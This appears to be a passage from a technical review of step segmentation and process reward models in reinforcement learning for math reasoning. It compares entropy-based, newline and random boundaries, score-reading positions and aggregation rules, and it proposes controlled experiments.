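The Geo3K result is also strange because training with newline steps left the model one point worse on Geo3K, the problems it had trained on, but improved it by 7 points on LogicVista and nearly 12 on MathVerse, which were not in its training data. Less informative credit should slow learning on all three. The newline run may have had a problem specific to Geo3K, such as trouble with the answer format. If so, the 11-point gap exaggerates the benefit of entropy-based segments.

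The differences are smaller on the other benchmarks. Prompted steps beat entropy segments by 0.8 points on LogicVista, or about four problems out of 450, while entropy segments led by 3 points on MathVerse. Across four general benchmarks, entropy segments averaged 72.36%, compared with 71.76% for prompted steps and 71.33% for newlines. Prompting for steps also changes what the policy writes, so the comparison with entropy segments doesn't isolate the effect of boundary position.

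SAPO with entropy-based steps scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than GRPO on the three benchmarks in the table. Much of its lead over other cuts on Geo3K and MathVerse comes from those cuts scoring lower than no steps. SAPO's newline version is therefore a poor proxy for newline steps in general.

SAPO's large lead over PPO is also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, so a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of less than 0.01. In SAPO, 100 tokens make up about 30 segments, and the same reward has a weight of 0.74.

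### PRPO: scores from an existing PRM

PRPO is the only one of these methods that uses a PRM. Ding and colleagues split each solution at up to five entropy peaks, score the segments with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and combine the scores with the final reward. A token in a segment with PRM score $r$ has the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289} + R - \text{mean}(R)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a penalty for solutions over 1,024 tokens. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1.

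If half the solutions in a group are right, a segment with a score of 0.95 has an advantage of 0.56 even in a wrong solution, so the update encourages it. The update discourages a segment with a score of 0.1 even in a right solution, because its advantage there is −0.38.

PRPO reached 64.4% on MATH500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.2% for GRPO and 49.8% for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt. PRPO with random boundaries scored 2.4%. That run must have collapsed, because a policy that learned little from uninformative scores would have stayed near its starting level.

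Ding and colleagues suggest that random segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so that any score rewards some mistakes or punishes some good work. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO treats the entire solution as one segment, which mixes good and bad reasoning even more, and its training still worked.

The way PRPO uses the scores is a more likely cause. GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, so the update encourages some solutions and discourages others. PRPO compares PRM scores with a fixed 0.5. If random cuts led the PRM to give every segment a score of 0.1, the advantages in the example above would be −0.38 in right solutions and −2.38 in wrong ones, so the update would discourage both.

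Random cuts could well produce such scores. Qwen's documentation for this PRM recommends ending steps at blank lines and inserting a special marker after each step, where the PRM's score is read. Ding and colleagues don't describe how they mark their segments. A random boundary often falls in the middle of a word or formula, and the PRM had little training on scoring at such points. Entropy is often high at the start of a line or sentence, and PRPO cuts just before the uncertain token, so many of its segments end with a complete line. Cutting at blank lines or newlines would therefore be the natural comparison, but Ding and colleagues tested only random and equal-length cuts.

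The paper also describes how step scores can shorten solutions. If early segments score below average, the update makes them less likely, and the policy then reaches the higher-scoring later segments less often. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM scores alone, its responses became short and meaningless. They add the final reward to prevent this.

Entropy-based boundaries do not prevent collapse either. In another run with these boundaries, Ding and colleagues compared each PRM score with the average of the current scores instead of with 0.5. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch (pass through the training data). They report 64.0% for this run, evidently measured before the collapse. If they had also reported a pre-collapse score for the random-cut run, it should have been close to the starting level or better, unless that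 run collapsed almost immediately.

Equal-length segments scored 29.8%, much better than random ones, though both kinds of boundary are placed without regard to meaning. Part of this gap may be due to how soon each run became unstable. It is unclear whether 29.8% is a decline from the untrained model's score, which might be well below 49.8% without worked examples.

This comparison doesn't fully control for the number of segments either. PRPO's spacing rule can leave a solution with only two or three segments, while the equal-length version always makes six. Fewer boundaries mean fewer chances that the PRM will score an awkward fragment.

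PRM-Avg, a simpler way of using the PRM, did nearly as well as PRPO. It adds the average step score to the final reward and, like GRPO, gives every token the same advantage. It scored 64.0%, solving two fewer problems than PRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PRM-Avg scored 71.0%, PRPO 72.0% and GRPO 69.8%. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore seems to come from having a PRM, and little from assigning the scores to separate segments. Calling the PRM raised the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds.

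### Boundaries that move as the policy learns

Training changes the policy's confidence, so in all four methods the boundaries can move during a run.

Some boundaries should disappear during training. If a policy is equally likely to multiply by 24 or by 600, and only 24 is right, training should make 24 more likely. Once its probability reaches 0.98, the entropy is only 0.10 nats, and a boundary there would usually isolate a very small change in $V$. But if noisy rewards push the policy towards 600, the boundary also disappears, and confidence-based cutting can't detect the mistake.

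When "so" and "thus" lead to the same $V$, training doesn't systematically favor either. Entropy can therefore stay high at wording choices like this one while it falls at the choices that affect the answer. If this is common, a growing share of the boundaries will be at wording choices as training goes on.

This complicates Ding and colleagues' reply that the peaks stay easy to find because high-entropy tokens tend to gain entropy. A token whose entropy stays high throughout training may mark a choice that makes no difference.

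Their evidence comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues, who took solutions from the fully trained model and computed the entropy that earlier versions of the model assigned to the same text. The overlap with the untrained model's top 20% of positions fell slowly, from 98.9% after 16 training steps to the 86.7% mentioned earlier. Two random selections would share only 20%, so the pattern is very stable. But this evidence also has limited application to PRPO, which uses at most five peaks, less than 1% of a 600-token solution. The top five positions could change almost completely while the top 20% stayed much the same.

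Their training method also differed from PRPO's. It used clip-higher, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and helps keep entropy up, and it left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. PRPO uses the standard clipping limit and a small penalty. The evidence therefore applies better to SHAPE, which also uses clip-higher and no penalty.

In other runs, policies became more uniform. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K with GRPO, the number of different responses fell steadily while training accuracy kept rising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO's entropy collapsed and its responses became very short, while SAPO kept both entropy and response length higher. That PPO run may have been unusually poor, though, since PPO left the 3-billion-parameter model with 21.8% accuracy on Geo3K, below the untrained model's 27.3%.

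SPO's segments get longer as the policy grows more confident. If the share of tokens below its threshold falls from 10% to 4%, the average segment grows from 50 tokens to 125. A short solution could then become a single segment and lose its step-level credit. SAPO's quota puts more boundaries where the policy is nearly certain as confidence grows. SHAPE's fixed number of segments avoids both problems as long as enough tokens exceed its entropy threshold.

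Boundaries that move during training are also riskier in PRPO than in SPO. SPO's segment advantages add up to the final reward minus the estimated value of the question, so moving a boundary cannot raise the total. PRPO's scores have no such constraint, so training will favour any phrasings that happen to put boundaries where the PRM gives high scores, even when they don't improve the answer. To test whether the boundaries still mark changes in $V$, one could split a fixed set of solutions with successive versions of the policy, then run rollouts at the old and new boundaries.

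## Where step scores are read and how they are combined

Lightman and colleagues get all of a PRM's step scores from a single pass over the finished solution. A PRM can produce a score after any token, even where no training step ended, so its users choose step boundaries twice, once for the training labels and once for reading the scores. AdaptiveStep normally uses low-confidence tokens for both, so its main results can't show which choice matters.

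### The same PRM read at different positions

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues took four trained PRMs and changed only where they read the scores. For each problem, they used each PRM to score 64 solutions and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They compared reading scores at the usual positions, which were low-confidence tokens for the two AdaptiveStep PRMs and line breaks for the other two, with reading them at five random positions in each solution.

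| PRM | Usual positions | Accuracy there | At five random positions | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPRM-L | Low confidence | 90.45% | 90.22% | −3 |
| ASPRM-M | Low confidence | 85.82% | 86.96% | +15 |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% | −4 |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% | −13 |

The last column assumes that the test set was GSM8K, with its 1,319 problems.

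When step scores were read at low-confidence tokens, ASPRM-L picked right answers to three more problems and ASPRM-M to 15 fewer. Each accuracy has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, but both readings are used to choose from the same 64 solutions, so a paired test is fairer. It counts only the problems where one reading leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. A gap of three or four problems could be chance even if every such problem favoured the same reading (p = 0.25 and 0.125). The gap of 15 would be significant at the 5% level only if there were fewer than about 50 such problems, and the gap of 13 only if there were fewer than about 37.

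Liu and colleagues don't report those counts. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) reports them for a different comparison, between two rules for combining the same PRM scores. The rules picked different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K problems, but only six problems changed between right and wrong, three in each direction. If changing the reading position also changes the result on so few problems, the 15-problem gap in favour of random positions may be real.

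Training on varied positions may explain ASPRM-M's result, as Liu and colleagues say, but the evidence is weak. When scores came from random positions, Math-Shepherd, which was trained only on complete lines, lost just one more problem than ASPRM-L did. Only ER-PRM's loss suggests that training on lines makes a PRM depend on them.

The experiment also changes the number of scores, since every solution gets five in the random condition while the number of low-confidence tokens varies. It doesn't test the AdaptiveStep PRMs read at line breaks or the older PRMs read at low-confidence tokens. Both combinations would be informative, and neither would require new training.

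### How often to score

Where a PRM's score is read may matter little, because the score often changes little between nearby steps. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared scores two steps apart, with steps ending at blank lines, and found that more than half of the differences were below 1% of the score range. If the score drops at a mistake and stays low, almost any later reading will reflect the mistake.

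Chen and colleagues then varied how often a search checks partial solutions with the PRM. After each check, the search keeps the best ones, extends each by several steps without checking, and branches again. With a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH500, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy, while checking every step gave about 87.5% and took four times as much computation. A weaker 3-billion-parameter general model did best on the same problems with a check at every step.

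They suggest that sparser checks avoid noise from scoring incomplete fragments of reasoning. If so, that is a reason not to read scores mid-sentence. But fewer checks also mean fewer branches and more computation left for other candidates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the quality of the scores. It does suggest that the best frequency depends on the policy, so a single quota, such as AdaptiveStep's 2%, may not suit every policy. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also treats the frequency as something to optimise, and notes that much earlier work fixed it in advance.

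### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution. The usual rules are the lowest step score, the product of all the scores, their mean, and the last score. Some groups use the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores. These rules can disagree about the same scores, as in this made-up case with a three-step solution A and a six-step solution B:

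| Rule | A: 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | B: 0.95, 0.95, 0.70, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |
| Product | 0.61 | 0.54 | A |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.91 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.90 | B |
| Last | 0.85 | 0.95 | B |

Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that every step is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues define it. Taking the minimum instead judges a solution by its lowest-scoring step.

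Neither interpretation fits a PRM trained on rollouts, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* points out. Such a PRM in effect predicts $V$, which a mistake lowers at every later step, so a product counts the same mistake repeatedly. The last score already takes the whole solution into account, and the paper recommends it for these PRMs. Its own results are more mixed. They give average accuracy over seven benchmarks when each PRM chose among eight solutions:

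| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd, as released | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model trained on Lightman and colleagues' data | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

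The last score wins clearly only in the first row. The two RLHFlow PRMs, which follow Math-Shepherd's training method, do best with the product.

Differences were also small in other comparisons. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score averaged 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0 points higher than the product for three of the policies. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the minimum but kept the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. The maximum did clearly worst in that paper, since it lets one good step hide mistakes elsewhere.

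A point either way is still important here, since a different rule could plausibly have reversed ASPRM-M's narrow loss to Math-Shepherd.

Scoring solutions by their last step score would also provide a simple test of AdaptiveStep. A solution ends at the same token however it is divided, so under this rule the step boundaries can affect training but not where the score is read. If ASPRM-L did as well with its last score as with its minimum, its intermediate scores would not improve Best-of-N results. This is plausible because *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found that, for four of the PRMs it examined, including Math-Shepherd, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

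### More steps, lower scores

AdaptiveStep uses the minimum, and the minimum depends on how many scores there are. Suppose that a PRM gives each correct step a falsely low score 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a correct solution with $n$ steps gets at least one such score is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 9.6% for five steps and 26.1% for 15. Dividing the same solution more finely therefore makes it more likely to lose, although nothing in its text has changed. Real errors are less independent than this because neighbouring scores tend to agree, so the true increase is probably smaller. More readings also give the PRM more chances to notice a real mistake.

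The product has the same problem more directly. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.90 for five steps and 0.74 for 15. Zheng tested the effect by deleting a step from one of 32 candidate solutions, replacing another candidate with the shortened copy, and scoring it again. Across seven PRMs and two benchmarks, the deletion changed the choice an average of 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. When the copy had not replaced the previous winner, every changed choice went to the shortened solution. The product was also about ten points less stable than the minimum, so the minimum is safer. For the Qwen PRM, the gap between the product and the geometric mean was only one to two points and could be due to chance.

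The mean avoids this penalty but can hide mistakes. One step scored 0.1 among four scored 0.95 gives a mean of 0.78. With 14 steps at 0.95 instead of four, the mean rises to 0.89.

With newline steps, this effect mostly penalises solutions with many lines. AdaptiveStep's single threshold gives more steps to solutions where the policy was often unsure, so the effect penalises those instead. Suppose a PRM learned nothing and outputs random scores for two solutions, one with five steps and one with 15. The lowest of the 20 scores belongs to the 15-step solution 75% of the time, so the minimum rule picks the five-step solution 75% of the time. With AdaptiveStep's steps, this selects for the policy's confidence. If confident solutions are right more often, the PRM would beat random choice even though its scores are random.

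Step length may add to this effect. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, by duplicating text or rewriting it at greater length, and found that PRMs scored the longer versions higher. Correcting for this bias raised Best-of-16 accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 49.2% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy. Confidence-based cutting makes short steps where the policy's confidence is low and long ones where it is high, so the same bias could favour confident passages. This could happen only if the PRM can see where the previous step ended, because the cuts don't change the text.

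The scoring-position experiment removed the link between hesitation and step count by reading scores at five random positions in each solution. ASPRM-L then solved three fewer problems and ASPRM-M solved 15 more, so the link probably explains little of their accuracy on GSM8K. It could matter more on harder problems, where the number of low-confidence tokens may vary more between solutions.

Three controls would test this properly:

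1. Read every solution at the same number of positions, for example its five least confident tokens, and compare this with five random positions.
2. Keep each solution's step lengths but shuffle their order. Every solution then has as many steps as before, with the same lengths, but the boundaries no longer fall on the uncertain tokens. If accuracy stays the same, their placement didn't matter at test time.
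3. Drop the PRM and choose the solution with the fewest tokens below the threshold, or with the highest average log-probability. A PRM that can't beat this baseline has added nothing to the policy's own confidence.

All three can reuse the existing solutions and PRMs, so they would take far less computation than retraining a PRM on randomly placed boundaries.

### Matching scores to lines and paragraphs

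People and benchmarks divide solutions into larger units. Lightman and colleagues' annotators labelled whole lines. The task in ProcessBench is to find the first step that contains an error or report that there is none. To label steps with an AI judge, Qwen's developers used a prompt that numbered the paragraphs, and instructed the judge to stop at the first wrong one. Testing a PRM whose steps can end mid-sentence against such labels requires converting between the two kinds of step.

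The simplest conversion is to ignore the training boundaries and read the PRM's score at the end of each paragraph. AdaptiveStep's results at random positions suggest that its PRMs might still give useful scores there, although choosing a solution is a different task from locating an error. Another option is to keep reading scores at low-confidence points, give each paragraph the lowest score inside it, and report the first paragraph whose score falls below some cut-off.

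The second conversion can place an error one line too late. In the shirt problem, AdaptiveStep has a boundary right after the wrong "20", so a low score there correctly marks the first line. If the policy's confidence in that number had been high, the next boundary would have been at "Then", the first word of the second line. The score there would reflect the mistake in the first line, but the conversion would assign the error to the second. An extra reading at the end of each paragraph solves this, and also gives a score to paragraphs without any low-confidence token.

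Step count also matters here because a single false alarm before the real error makes the prediction wrong, and paragraphs with more readings have more chances to cause one. Using only the readings at paragraph ends avoids this, but locates the error less precisely than confidence-based steps were meant to.

The main experiments on confidence-based PRMs, including the ProcessBench tests by Cao and colleagues, do not use such a conversion, so their results provide little evidence about finding errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels beat one trained on 264,000 with human labels in Best-of-8, by 65.9% to 64.9%, but scored lower on ProcessBench, by 40.1 to 56.5. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at locating the first error in wrong solutions and its accuracy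 at accepting correct ones.

### Steps that people can check

Lightman and colleagues say that one advantage of step-level supervision is that it is easy to interpret. Some of this advantage is lost when a step ends inside a formula. One of AdaptiveStep's steps in the shirt problem is "take 25% off: 40 −", which a reviewer can't call true or false. The reviewer could judge whether the solution is still on track, but only by predicting how the formula will continue. Annotators given the choice of positive, negative or neutral would probably mark many such fragments neutral.

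Complete sentences are easier to label consistently than fragments. Yoon and colleagues had two experts sort 100 steps that ended at newlines or sentence ends into visual perception and textual reasoning. The experts' agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Judging whether a step is correct is harder, so agreement on correctness may be lower. To measure how much fragments reduce agreement, two people could label the same solutions for correctness, once split into lines and once into confidence-based steps.

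The units a PRM scores can differ from the units a person reads. An interface could show the whole line "We take 25% off: 40 − 10 = 20" and highlight the "20", where the score fell. The reviewer could then check a complete equation, and the highlight would locate the mistake more exactly than a score for the whole line. But the highlight helps only if the score falls at the mistake itself, and the published experiments don't test this.
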